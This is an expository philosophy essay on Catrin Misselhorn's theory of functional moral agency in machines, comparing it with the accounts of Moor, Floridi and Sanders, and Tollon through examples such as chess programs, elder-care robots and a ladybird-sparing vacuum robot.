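# Catrin Misselhorn's account of machines as moral agents

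## What does Misselhorn claim, and why call a machine an agent at all?

Catrin Misselhorn is a German philosopher at the University of Göttingen, and before that at Stuttgart, who works on the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence. One of her main questions is whether a machine can act morally. She thinks moral agency comes in degrees and that some machines can have a limited form of it, which she calls functional. A machine has this form if it acts for moral reasons, and having internal states that function as beliefs and desires do in people is enough for that. The machine need not be conscious or have free will. It is not morally responsible for what it does, and it falls well short of the full moral agency humans have.

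The moral decisions Misselhorn has in mind can be very small. One example in *Grundfragen der Maschinenethik* (2018), her main book on the subject, is whether a robot vacuum cleaner should suck up a ladybird, drive round it or chase it away, and whether it should treat a spider the same way. She counts this as a moral decision because it depends on whether one may kill animals for the sake of cleaning. Ordinary vacuum robots cannot make it, but she mentions a Roomba-based prototype that takes the lives of insects into account and has an optional kill button for spiders. Robots that look after old people face harder decisions. In the slides for a talk, *Programmierte Moral* (2018), she asks how often and how insistently a care system should remind someone to eat, drink or take their medicine, and when it should call the family or a medical service because a person has not moved for a while.

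Misselhorn developed her account over about a decade. "Robots as Moral Agents?" (2013) appeared in a selection of papers, published by Iudicium, from the 2011 annual conference of the German Association for Social Science Research on Japan, which was devoted to ethics. Her 2018 book, published in Germany by Reclam, has a chapter on machines as moral agents (pages 70 to 90). According to her introduction, the chapter sets out a gradual account on which artificial systems can be moral agents in a functional sense if they meet certain conditions. She also wrote an English survey article for the journal *Society* that year. For a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI, Misselhorn (2022) wrote a chapter on artificial moral agents, which the editors describe as AI systems that can pick out what matters morally in a situation and decide and act accordingly. Her essay *Artificial Systems In-Between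 Humans and Artifacts* (2022) looks back over three of her books and places AI systems somewhere between people and mere artefacts. Her core claim stays much the same throughout, but her definition of an agent shifts slightly in a way that matters.

### The terms the account needs

Machine ethics is the branch of ethics that asks whether machines can and should make moral decisions, and by what standards. Misselhorn contrasts this ethics for machines with an ethics for people who deal with machines. Most of the older ethics of technology is for people. A philosopher who writes about nuclear power, for example, asks what people should do with reactors. Artificial morality is the attempt to build systems with moral capacities. The name follows "artificial intelligence". AI researchers try to model or simulate human cognitive abilities, and Misselhorn describes artificial morality as the corresponding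 attempt for moral decision-making and agency.

The rest of the vocabulary comes from the philosophy of mind. Intentionality is the property mental states have of being about something, as a belief that the kettle is on is about the kettle. The term does not refer specifically to intending. A mental state, such as tasting coffee or feeling guilty, is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever injury causes and whatever then causes wincing and avoidance, a description that does not require neurons.

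Misselhorn bases her account of reasons on the belief-desire theory, which goes back to David Hume and which she calls the standard theory in philosophy. On this theory, a reason for an action combines a belief with a pro-attitude. To believe something is to hold it true. A pro-attitude, typically a desire, represents something as to be brought about. In her example, Misselhorn goes to the library because she wants to read Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and believes that she will find it there. The belief would give her no reason to go if she didn't want to read the book, and she might go to a bookshop instead if she didn't believe the library had it. Some versions of the theory add an intention, which determines which desire takes effect and includes some plan of action, because people have many desires they never act on.

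A moral reason has the same structure, with a moral pro-attitude in place of an ordinary one. Suppose a utilitarian judges it good to maximise pleasure, and believes that donating to a certain charity will produce the best overall balance of pleasure over pain. The judgement and the belief together give the utilitarian a moral reason to donate.

This theory is a natural starting point for someone who wants to allow that machines can be agents. It requires one state that represents how things are and another that represents how they ought to be. As it stands, it sets no condition on what those states consist of or whether being in them feels like anything. Misselhorn proposes that a machine can have functional equivalents of both.

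### Agency in degrees

All this presupposes that a machine can be an agent of some kind. We ordinarily distinguish what someone does, such as jumping into a pool, from what merely happens to them, such as slipping into it. Misselhorn extends agency beyond human beings. Her scale runs from purposeful animal behaviour, such as a spider walking across a table, to human action with intentionality, self-consciousness and free will. Other animals, group agents (a company or a committee that acts as a body) and some artificial systems, including chess programs, fall in between.

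A thing's place on the scale depends on its autonomy and its intelligence. Misselhorn calls a system autonomous if it operates without outside intervention, as the vacuum robot does when it gets round the house without anyone steering it. Kant instead uses the word for beings that set their own ends. A system has more autonomy the more flexible and adaptive its behaviour is, for instance because it can learn. Intelligence here is the ability to reason about some domain. An agent and its environment must also be able to act on each other, which Misselhorn regards as necessary for agency but not sufficient.

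A chess program meets these conditions in a narrow field. It represents the position of the pieces, works out which moves the rules permit, and calculates which of them is most promising for winning. Misselhorn therefore counts it as an artificial agent, though not a moral one. A moral agent would have to process the morally relevant features of a situation in a comparable way.

"Scale" is a slightly loose word, since autonomy and intelligence can vary separately. A spider finds its way through surroundings that nobody has prepared for it, while a chess program reasons better than any person, but only about chess. Neither clearly ranks above the other. Misselhorn can accept this because she says that agents differ in the type of their autonomy and intelligence as well as in the degree.

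Misselhorn's 2022 essay doesn't set a minimum for how much of each an agent needs. A thermostat runs unsupervised and interacts with the room, and one could argue, at a stretch, that it reasons in a very small way about temperature. Someone who treats agency as a matter of degree can accept the thermostat as a limiting case. But then we learn little from hearing that something is an agent unless we also know roughly where it falls on the scale.

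In the 2013 paper, Misselhorn started from two somewhat different conditions, that an agent originates its own behaviour and that it acts for reasons. Sombetzki (2016), in *Roboterethik*, a survey of robot ethics, contrasts the first condition with the purely negative idea of autonomy that some other writers use, which requires only that nobody compels or directly controls the system. Misselhorn also requires that internal factors, over which the agent has a certain control, determine what it does. Sombetzki classes this as a compatibilist view, on which an action can be free even though something determines it, so long as the right thing (here, the agent's own preferences) does the determining.

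On such a view, whether the agent got its reasons through upbringing or programming is secondary. The same author, now under the name of Loh, repeats the point in a shorter article, also called *Roboterethik*. In that article Loh, not Misselhorn, describes programming as a "hard" form of upbringing and upbringing as a very "soft" form of programming.

Origination and acting for reasons in the 2013 version roughly correspond to autonomy and intelligence in the later one, but the later version demands less of an agent. It counts the spider on the table as an agent, though it is doubtful at best whether the spider crosses the table for a reason in Hume's sense. In effect, Misselhorn later makes reasons matter for moral agency but not for agency as such, which fits better with how people talk about animals.

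### Is it the programmer who decides?

The obvious objection is that the programmers made the decisions and the machine only carries them out, much as an alarm clock rings at the hour somebody set.

Misselhorn replies with the example of chess. The developers of a chess program do not, and could not, directly specify the best move in each position. The program plays far better than they do, and none of them could compete with a world champion. In the 2018 book Misselhorn adds the board game Go, which people had long thought too complex for a computer. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind had trained on a large number of human games, beat some of the best players in the world. AlphaGo Zero followed at the end of 2017. Its developers gave it only the rules, and by playing against itself it soon far surpassed the older version. The developers could not directly determine which move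 either system would make.

Elsewhere in the book, Misselhorn uses noughts and crosses to show that intelligence depends on how a system solves a problem and not just on whether it does. There are only 255,168 possible games, so a programmer can generate all of them, mark the ones that win, and have the program read its next move off a list. She thinks most people would not call this method intelligent. Saying that the programmer decided the moves is close to literally true of such a program, but not of AlphaGo Zero.

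Misselhorn has stated the conclusion with varying strength. In the book, she says that progress in AI increasingly blurs the line between the machine's decision and the programmer's. In the essay, she says that the chess example "arguably refutes" the objection. She also suggests there that a game against a chess program would lose its point if the player ascribed no agency at all to the opponent. This is her weakest argument on the matter. People happily practise tennis against a ball machine, and even where players naturally treat a program as an opponent, that is a fact about them and doesn't show that the program is an agent.

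Misselhorn admits that software determines what the program does. She calls the program's unpredictability an "epistemic point", because it concerns what programmers and users can foresee and control once the program is running. But she thinks human beings could be in the same position. Even if the laws of nature fully determined everything people do, human behaviour would still be beyond prediction and control, at least today, and determinism would be no reason to deny that people are agents. She adds that indeterminism would not help, because it only introduces chance, which seems to be as much of a problem for agency as determinism is.

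This reply works against one form of the objection. If a machine cannot be an agent because its software determines its moves, then people in a deterministic world cannot be agents either, and few critics will want to say that. But a critic can object instead that programmers have plans for their machines, whereas the laws of nature have no plans for anybody. Somebody decided that the chess program should try to win, however surprising its play. AlphaGo Zero found its own way of playing, but its developers set the aim. This matters more in moral cases than in chess because moral decisions naturally raise the question of whose values are at work. A care robot may balance privacy against health risks in ways its makers did not foresee while still weighing exactly the considerations they gave it.

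The chess reply doesn't answer this. The 2013 formulation does, because it holds that the origin of the reasons matters little, provided that they are now among the internal factors that determine what the agent does. People don't choose their upbringing either. How persuasive this is depends on the condition that the agent has a certain control over those factors. Adults can examine the values they grew up with and drop some of them, but a chess program can't revise a way of scoring positions that its developers fixed. AlphaGo Zero comes a bit closer, since it changed its own evaluation of positions through play, but it could not question the goal of winning.

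Unpredictability is not enough to make something an agent. Nobody can predict or control the weather a month ahead, or the fall of a roulette ball, and neither is an agent. Misselhorn at one point gives the lack of predictability and control as the reason for speaking of artificial agents, which on its own would count too many things as agents. In the essay, she writes more carefully that a chess program is an agent insofar as its behaviour is goal-directed and intelligent, meaning that what it does is suited to reaching its objective. She makes the additional point that its programmers cannot predict or control its moves.

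Unpredictability does not look necessary for agency either. Some chess programs, at fixed settings, always give the same move in the same position. Anyone who runs a second copy can know each move in advance, and it would be odd if running that copy stopped the first from being an agent. Misselhorn's comparison with human beings supports the same conclusion. If people in a deterministic world are agents, this can hardly be because nobody has yet managed to predict them. Unpredictability is still evidence that the programmer did not pick the particular move, which is a fair answer to the objection in its simple form. Whether the machine picked the move, in a sense that justifies calling it an agent, depends on what happens inside it between the goal and the move.

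## What must a machine have to act for moral reasons?

Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, her 2022 handbook chapter, builds her answer on the belief-desire theory. Her argument comes down to four steps:

1. A moral action springs from a moral reason.
2. A moral reason consists of a moral pro-attitude and a belief about how to act on it.
3. A machine can have internal states that play for it the roles that pro-attitudes and beliefs play for people.
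4. A machine with such states can therefore act for moral reasons in a functional sense.

Most of the dispute is about whether machines can have beliefs and desires at all. Donald Davidson thought that these states require complex linguistic abilities, which he believed only humans have. Fred Dretske was willing to ascribe them to animals but was sceptical about machines because they lack the right kind of history. For Misselhorn, the answer depends on what it takes to ascribe a belief or a desire to anything.

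### Between Dennett and Fodor

On a common reading, Daniel Dennett requires very little of a machine. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. If we predict a chess computer's play best by assuming that it wants to win and thinks a certain rook move will help, we may ascribe that desire and belief to it, whatever is going on inside. Dennett wrote in 1973 that some computers "undeniably are intentional systems" in this sense, but he left open whether any computer could be conscious or have thoughts.

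Misselhorn thinks this makes moral agency too easy for machines. It also gives little help to anyone who wants to build a moral agent, because it treats the machine as a black box. An engineer could learn from Dennett how a considerate care robot would behave, but not what to put inside it. Dennett's defenders would deny that he deals only in useful fictions. According to *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis that defends a functionalist view of machine beliefs, interpretivists (who ascribe beliefs to whatever we can effectively explain by them) mean the ascription literally. Even a literal ascription doesn't tell the engineer how to build the robot.

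Misselhorn therefore asks for functional equivalents, internal states whose function in the machine is analogous to that of beliefs and pro-attitudes in people. Whether a state counts as equivalent depends on how one specifies the function, and functionalists disagree about how to specify it.

Machine functionalists equate the mind with a Turing machine, the abstract model of a computer that works through symbols step by step according to fixed rules. They specify its states in a machine table, a list of conditionals of the form "if the machine is in state Sᵢ and gets input Iⱼ, it produces output Oₖ and moves into state Sₗ". For example, a medicine dispenser that is in the state "dose due" and gets the input "drawer unopened" might sound a reminder and move into the state "reminded once". A machine state is equivalent to a belief if it occupies the same place in the table as the belief does.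 Misselhorn calls this the most straightforward view for artificial morality. It is easy enough to apply to the machine, but nobody has written out the table for a person, so there is little to compare the machine with.

Analytic functionalists take the roles of mental states from what people ordinarily mean by words like "belief" and "desire". The inputs are things in the surroundings, the outputs are bodily movements, and common sense supplies the links. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there is water in the kitchen will tend to go there. Psycho-functionalists take the roles from scientific psychology instead, and may describe them down to the level of neurons. A care robot that tracks whether its user has fallen, and calls for help if so, might well have something equivalent to a belief by the common-sense standard. It could still fail the psychologist's standard, for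 instance because it stores and retrieves information quite differently from human memory.

Simple machine functionalists also treat each belief as a single state without parts. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs must have internal structure. The thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John have the same parts in a different arrangement, which explains why they are related. People can form indefinitely many new thoughts because they can combine such parts in new ways. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor described thinking as computation over structured symbols that resemble sentences.

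Misselhorn says that Fodor's theory makes it extremely difficult for machines to be moral agents, but doesn't say exactly why. Presumably it's because Fodor was offering a theory of how the human mind really works, and a machine would have to share much of that organisation to qualify. Structured symbols can hardly be the obstacle, since plenty of ordinary programs work with them.

Misselhorn's own view lies in between. Unlike Dennett, she requires internal states, but she doesn't assume that the human mind is itself a computer program. In the 2018 book, she also insists that one can work on an ethics for machines without supposing that people are only moral machines. She recommends this middle course as the most fruitful one for design, but she doesn't say how much of a belief's role a state has to play before it counts as equivalent to a belief.

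### Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires

John Searle's Chinese Room, from 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program could never be enough for thought. Searle imagines himself in a room, carrying out a computer program by hand. People outside push Chinese symbols under the door, and he looks them up in a rule book that lists which symbols to send back but not what any of them mean. His answers make sense to the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand them. A computer running the same program would have no information that Searle lacks. He concludes that manipulating symbols by their form (syntax) isn't enough to understand what they mean (semantics).

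Searle allows that machines can have derivative intentionality, which depends on the intentionality of their programmers. A chess computer that "wants" to take the bishop has at most this kind, according to SIUE's *Searle*, a course summary of his views from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville.

Misselhorn doesn't try to refute Searle. She says that even if he is right and machines have no real mental states, they can still have states that function as beliefs and desires do. These states lack phenomenal consciousness and have only derived intentionality, which programmers and users give them. She calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and she thinks they are enough for functional moral agency.

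This concession does little to weaken her argument, which only requires states with the right roles. She doesn't deny that a care robot lacks a real understanding of what privacy is, so a critic who raises this objection would also have to show that acting for a moral reason, even in her limited sense, requires real understanding.

The prefix "quasi-" comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who used it for emotional responses to fiction. Readers who weep for Anna Karenina feel something very like pity, including the bodily changes, but they don't believe that she exists. Walton calls this a quasi-emotion. Misselhorn reverses this: Walton's readers have the feeling without the belief that normally accompanies it, while a machine has a state that functions as a belief without any feeling. One could take the reversal a little further than she does. Quasi-pity also lacks part of pity's usual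 role, since no reader tries to pull Anna off the railway line. A machine's quasi-belief that someone has fallen, by contrast, is useful only because it leads to a call for help.

*Artificial Moral Agency* argues for dropping the prefix "quasi". If a belief is simply a state with a certain role, then a machine state with that role is a belief, and the prefix only complicates matters. The missing feeling makes no difference, since the standard accounts of belief don't require that believing something feel like anything. This seems right about feeling. Misselhorn's better reason for the prefix is that a machine's intentionality is derived, though a functionalist who rejects Searle's argument won't accept that either. But she can stay neutral here, because if Searle is wrong, her machines have more than the quasi-beliefs she claimed for them.

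### A worked example: whether to alert the family

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, sketches a machine that would have such states. It is for people who are mentally fit but physically frail and want to stay in their own homes. Researchers would first interview people in need of care to find out which values matter to them, such as health, privacy and autonomy. They would then write scenarios in which these values conflict, such as whether the system should constantly monitor someone's medical condition and report it to a hospital. In a training phase, the user would choose between options in the scenarios, and the system would use these choices to build a profile of how the user ranks the values. It would keep adjusting the profile as the user rates its later decisions. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, adds that the user must be able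 to override the system at any point.

The rule and numbers in this example are illustrative and not part of her design. Suppose the user has not moved for some time, and the system puts the risk to health at 0.6 and the intrusion on privacy at 0.5. It alerts the relatives if the weight of health times the risk is greater than the weight of privacy times the intrusion.

| User's weights | Health weight × risk | Privacy weight × intrusion | What the system does |
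|---|---|---|---|
| Health 0.7, privacy 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.15 | Alerts the relatives |
| Health 0.3, privacy 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.35 | Waits |

The estimate of risk works as a quasi-belief, because it represents the user's condition and changes with the evidence. The weights work as quasi-desires, because they determine what the system does in response. Both users are in the same condition and the system has the same evidence about each, but it treats them differently because they value different things.

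A weight of 0.7 differs from a mere record of what the user wants, which would be another quasi-belief, because the care system acts on it. When the comparison favours an alert, the system sends one. A survey company could keep the same number in a file without acting on it. Misselhorn remarks that artificial moral agents don't suffer from weakness of will, since they have no free will.

Now take a simple timer that alerts the relatives after four hours without movement. For the user who cares most about health, it may send the same alert at the same moment. But nothing in the timer stands for health or privacy, and it would send the alert for the other user as well. Whoever chose four hours may have weighed the two values, but then the weighing happened in that person's head. An observer who saw only the one alert could not tell the two devices apart. (Dennett could, but he would have to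 watch them with several users.)

Misselhorn draws a similar contrast using EthEl, a system that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson developed to remind old people to take their medicine. A doctor or nurse enters the greatest harm that a missed dose could do, how soon that harm would occur, and the greatest benefit of taking the medicine. As time passes, EthEl calculates how far the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy favour a reminder, and issues one when reminding the patient is preferable on balance. A more rigid device might call the doctor after every three refusals, whatever the medicine. Misselhorn prefers EthEl to such devices but still finds it too rigid, because it takes its principle for weighing the duties from the judgements of ethics experts and applies it to every user alike.

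### The limits she accepts

Functional moral agency covers only the cognitive side of morality. Engineers can model the function of an emotion such as guilt, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin has tried to do, but Misselhorn points out that the nagging feeling is missing. The machine's competence is also narrow. Her care system deals with care situations involving one particular user, while human morality potentially applies to anything.

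The system also can't reflect on its values or change them by itself. Misselhorn places functional moral agents at the conventional level in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scheme of moral development, where people follow given norms without challenging them. In practice she sees this as a strength. She argues in the 2019 paper that a care system that could question its moral decisions, or choose to act immorally, would put its user at serious risk.

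The illustration suggests that a lack of reflection also carries risks. For the user who puts privacy first, the system sends an alert only if 0.3 times the risk exceeds 0.35, so the risk would have to be greater than 1. If the risk is a probability, the system will never alert this user's relatives at that level of intrusion, even when it is certain that the user is in danger. A human carer would see at once that the rule was wrong. The designers could fix it, for instance by setting a level of risk above which the system always calls for help, but the system itself cannot notice the fault, and a user who is unconscious cannot override its decisions.

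On Misselhorn's account, functional moral agents so far also have at most some of the functional relations that characterise human moral agents, so their equivalence to humans is limited. Which relations count depends on the kind of functionalism one adopts.

### The last chatbot

In her 2022 essay, Misselhorn infers that functional moral agency depends on human purposes and interpretations, whereas full moral agents have their status intrinsically. Her example is a chatbot meant to recognise when someone is in a mental crisis and offer help, which she counts as a basic form of functional moral agency. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, she says, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to ascribe that status to it or to interpret the pixels on its display. The last surviving human, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

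In 2024, Misselhorn defended the same view by comparing moral machines to ChatGPT, which has never encountered an apple. We can take its output "apples are healthy" to mean that apples are healthy, but only because people already use those words that way. She thinks a machine likewise counts as moral only against the background of human moral practice.

This fits badly with her case against Dennett. She required real internal states so that whether a machine is a moral agent would not depend only on how we find it useful to describe it. But the day after the extinction, the chatbot has the same internal states as before, and they play the same roles. If it has still lost its status, those states weren't enough to make it a moral agent. On this point Misselhorn makes agency depend on observers more than Dennett does. For him, an intentional system is one whose behaviour people *can* predict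 by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that seems to stay true of the chatbot even when nobody is around to make the prediction.

Whether a machine is functionally equivalent to an agent depends on which kind of functionalism we mean. Once we have specified that, the answer is a fact about the machine and doesn't depend on anyone being there to interpret it. Similarly, we have to choose a scale before we can state a temperature, but the sea would still be warm or cold if nobody were left to measure it. Christian List takes a similar view in a 2021 passage that *Artificial Moral Agency* quotes. Interpretivists hold that being interpretable as an agent is what makes something an agent, whereas List considers it only good evidence of agency. On his view, a chatbot that outlasted all humans would remain whatever kind of agent it was before.

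The essay doesn't take up this tension, but Misselhorn could reply by appealing to derived intentionality. A functional moral agent would then need both internal states with the right roles and people whose practices give those states their meaning. The timer wouldn't qualify because it lacks such states, however fondly its owner talks about it, and here Misselhorn differs from Dennett. The chatbot still has the states, but it wouldn't qualify either, because the people whose practices gave them meaning are gone. Similarly, a banknote needs the right paper and printing but also a society that uses it as money.

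Searle would offer Misselhorn a more radical solution. Endicott (2020) reports in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* that Searle came to hold that even syntax exists only "in the eyes of the beholder". The chatbot would then have no program, and so no quasi-beliefs, without observers. But Misselhorn can't accept this without giving up her case against Dennett, because the internal states she requires would also be a matter of interpretation. She does better to treat the causal roles as facts about the machine, and only their meaning as something people supply.

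That makes her position consistent and is probably the best reply available to her, but it still assumes that derived meaning vanishes with the people it came from. This is plausible for money but less so for writing, since archaeologists don't suppose that a clay tablet means nothing because its last reader died three thousand years ago. If what the makers once meant is enough to sustain meaning, the chatbot's states keep theirs.

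Another reason the example is persuasive is that a crisis chatbot in an empty world has nobody to help. The vacuum robot with the ethics module, by contrast, could go on driving round ladybirds after the last human had died, because of the same internal states as before. The ladybirds would be as much at risk from it as they were before. It is hard to see why the death of its last interpreter would stop the robot from acting for a moral reason in the functional sense.

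## How does the account differ from those of Moor and of Floridi and Sanders?

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, published an influential classification of ethical machines in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restated it with examples. It has four types:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intends them. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So are the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the demand for slave boys as riders.
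- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. Examples are the alarm that warns a pilot who is too near the ground and the cash machine that checks an account before paying out.
- An explicit ethical agent itself identifies and processes ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor thought such robots still lay in the future. He imagined one that distributes aid after a hurricane and decides whom to help first.
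- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

The lower types have unethical counterparts. For example, a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam has a built-in vice. The boundaries between the types aren't sharp, since Moor allows that one machine can belong to several types and that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. The list is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025) asks how much it can help regulators now that the European Union has its AI Act.

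Misselhorn agrees with Moor that engineers should aim for explicit agents, which are more interesting than alarms and more realistic than artificial persons. But she doubts that the first two types are agents at all, because any good the watch does comes from how people use it, and the aircraft alarm's moral qualities are entirely due to its designers.

Her point about the alarm is a reason to deny that it is a *moral* agent, but she concludes more than that from it. On her own graded view, something such as a chess program can be an agent without being a moral agent, and an alarm that monitors altitude unsupervised arguably belongs near the bottom of the scale. In 2024, Misselhorn listed impact, implicit and explicit agents as three types of artificial moral agent without repeating her doubts, so the word "agent" perhaps matters little here.

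### What it takes to act from ethics

Moor says that explicit agents act from ethics and not merely according to it. Misselhorn's main addition is an account of what acting from ethics consists in. Moor had already supplied part of this account by explaining explicit agents through Dennett's intentional stance. We can predict what a robot will do, he says, given its belief in certain principles, its understanding of the facts and its desire to do the right thing. Similarly, he says that a word processor corrects our spelling because it "believes" we should spell the word differently. He allows that we can treat such talk as merely a tool for prediction, though he thinks it also roughly captures how information flows in the computer. Moor makes this last point only in passing, but Misselhorn requires that the machine have internal states that function as the belief and the desire.

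The difference affects how one would check a machine. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular version of the same argument, Moor suggests comparing a robot's decisions with human ones or asking the robot to justify them. He prefers the second method because people often disagree about the right decision. In his view, a robot would show its competence in an area if its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. For Misselhorn, a justification is one more output, and we would still need to know whether the considerations in it influenced the decision.

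Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two other early writers on machine morality, replace Moor's ladder with two scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. A hammer has neither, while a child safety lock has a little ethical sensitivity but no autonomy. They call the lock's case "operational morality" because its sensitivity comes entirely from its design. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and little sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a computer program for learning medical ethics, has a lot of sensitivity and little autonomy. Wallach and Allen count both the autopilot and MedEthEx as cases of "functional morality", which requires a capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them.

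Misselhorn points out that assessing a moral problem need not involve agency. A program can assess a dilemma in medical ethics and display the answer without taking any action on a patient's care. Her category of functional moral agents is therefore narrower than Wallach and Allen's similarly named category, because its members must act, and do so for a moral reason.

Misselhorn places explicit agents between Kant's prudent merchant and someone who acts from duty. The merchant charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business, so his conduct agrees with duty but doesn't come from it. Someone who acts from duty is honest because honesty is right. Explicit agents recognise the morally relevant features of a situation as such and respond because of them, so they would still have a reason to be honest if cheating became profitable, whereas the merchant would lose his. They don't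 act from duty, however, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law.

Only the first of these two shortfalls looks serious. A care robot falls below Kant's standard because it doesn't give itself the law it follows, not because it lacks temptation. Kant himself thought that a holy will, such as God's, would have no inclinations against the law and would be no worse for it. Moor makes a similar point when he asks why robots couldn't be more like angels than we are.

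### Floridi and Sanders: morality without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, both then at Oxford, require much less of a moral agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue for a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Animals and organisations can qualify as well as software.

Floridi and Sanders's method depends on levels of abstraction, which are sets of observables, the features one chooses to consider when describing something. Suppose three people are discussing a car. A collector mentions its anti-theft device and single previous owner, a mechanic its replacement engine and new paint, and an economist its running costs and resale value. All three describe the same car at different levels, and none describes it independently of any level.

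Floridi and Sanders think "agent" is a word we can apply only once we have fixed a level. If an agent is simply whatever produces an effect, then a person is an agent and so is an earthquake. They therefore choose a level with three more demanding criteria:

1. Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
2. Autonomy: it can also change state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

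Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of morally qualifiable action, meaning action that can cause good or evil. They judge the agent by setting a threshold on the observables. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. For example, we might describe a medicine dispenser by how many hours late it gives each dose, and set the threshold at two. The dispenser is good as long as no dose is more than two hours late, and one dose three hours late makes it evil. This standard is harsh, and Floridi later softened the wording so that an agent is evil insofar as its actions violate the threshold. In both versions, the reason for the delay doesn't affect the verdict.

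Floridi and Sanders distinguish being accountable for an action from being responsible for it. In their sense, an agent is accountable if it is the source of the good or the harm. The word often means more than that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the notions of responsibility and accountability sometimes overlap. Using the narrow sense, one can trace a harm to a program and correct or remove it without blaming it.

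Misselhorn agrees with much of Floridi and Sanders's account. Her minimal condition for agency, that agent and environment can act on each other, is close to their first criterion. She doesn't require consciousness either, and she calls agency without responsibility "the central mark of AI systems". They disagree about whether a moral agent must act for moral reasons. Suppose an email filter learns its user's habits and one day discards a message from a hospital, so that the user misses an operation. For Floridi and Sanders, causing this harm can be enough to make the filter a moral agent. For Misselhorn the filter isn't one, because nothing in it represents the user's health or anything else of moral importance.

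Misselhorn adds a condition to Floridi and Sanders's account but drops their requirement of adaptability, so each account can count systems as agents that the other excludes. She holds that learning gives a system more autonomy, but that a system that never changes its rules can still be an agent. A care robot with fixed weights for health and privacy, for example, could act for moral reasons in her sense and still fail the test of adaptability.

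Floridi's view has since moved further from Misselhorn's. In 2025 he described AI in general as agency without intelligence, whereas intelligence is one of the two dimensions along which she measures agency.

Another difficulty is that whether a machine looks autonomous can depend on the level of abstraction we choose. If we observe a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal or its fuel, its acceleration looks like a change without a stimulus, and so like autonomy. It no longer does once we include the pedal. Floridi denies that all levels are equally good, because we can compare them by how well they explain and fit the data. That is fair, but the choice of level then needs a defence in each case, and much of the argument over whether a machine is an agent will be about the level.

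### Tollon's argument from other minds

In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, a master's thesis at Stellenbosch University, Fabio Tollon (2019) defends the approach of Floridi and Sanders against anyone who requires moral agents to have mental states. He responds directly to the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who holds that a moral action must come from the agent's own internal mental state. Tollon replies that we can't verify such states even in each other, and only infer them from behaviour and from our own case. If moral agency required verifiable internal states, humans wouldn't be moral agents either, and an account that implies this must be mistaken. He recommends that we judge by what we can observe.

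Misselhorn doesn't discuss this argument, but she has good answers to it. A requirement can be correct even if we can't always check whether something meets it. People had diabetes long before anyone could measure blood sugar, and doctors who diagnosed it by its symptoms didn't have to think the disease consisted of them. Johnson's position requires that internal states be necessary for moral agency, not that we be able to verify them.

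Tollon's argument is also strongest against accounts that require consciousness, which Misselhorn's doesn't. Engineers can sometimes inspect the states she does require. A technician could, for example, open the profile in a care system, change the weight on privacy and watch the system behave differently. Nobody can inspect a person's values in this way, so the problem of other minds is easier for machines of this kind than for people.

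Tollon's use of "functionalism" is also somewhat unclear. He introduces it in the usual way, as a view about the roles of internal states, but then looks only at outward behaviour and reactions, which brings him closer to behaviourism. He reports that Floridi and Sanders use a level of abstraction that covers what a video camera would record in 30 seconds. In one footnote he says he is merely reporting this level and that it may be unsuitable for moral agency, but in the next he calls it the correct one. He also uses an email filter as an example of an adaptable agent, though 30 seconds of video would hardly show whether the filter had learned anything.

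Tollon disagrees with Misselhorn most clearly about responsibility. In a later journal article, *Do others mind?* (2021), he argues that we may one day face situations in which no human is responsible but a machine may be, even if nobody can punish it. Floridi and Sanders stop short of this claim, and Misselhorn rejects it.

### Six cases

The table applies the three accounts to the same machines. For cases their authors have not discussed, it gives the verdicts that the accounts' criteria seem to imply.

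| Case | Moor | Floridi and Sanders | Misselhorn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Impact agent at most | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Autopilot | Implicit agent | Agent only if it adapts; then a moral one, since it can do harm | Agent, but not a moral one |
| Chess program | No ethical role in ordinary play | Agent only if it learns; its moves normally do no good or evil | Agent, but not a moral one |
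| MedEthEx | Close to an explicit agent | Probably not an agent, since it waits for input | Handles moral questions, but probably not an agent |
| Vacuum robot that spares ladybirds | Explicit or implicit, depending on the module | Moral agent only if it adapts | Functional moral agent if the insect's life counts as a reason |
| Language-model agent | Explicit agent, if its justifications are good | Moral agent at a level where it adapts | Depends on what drives its actions |

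Whether MedEthEx counts as autonomous depends on how "autonomy" is read. Tollon counts the email filter as autonomous because it sorts messages without the user's help, although it does so only when messages arrive. On that looser reading, MedEthEx might qualify too. Misselhorn excludes it for the simpler reason that it hardly acts on its own.

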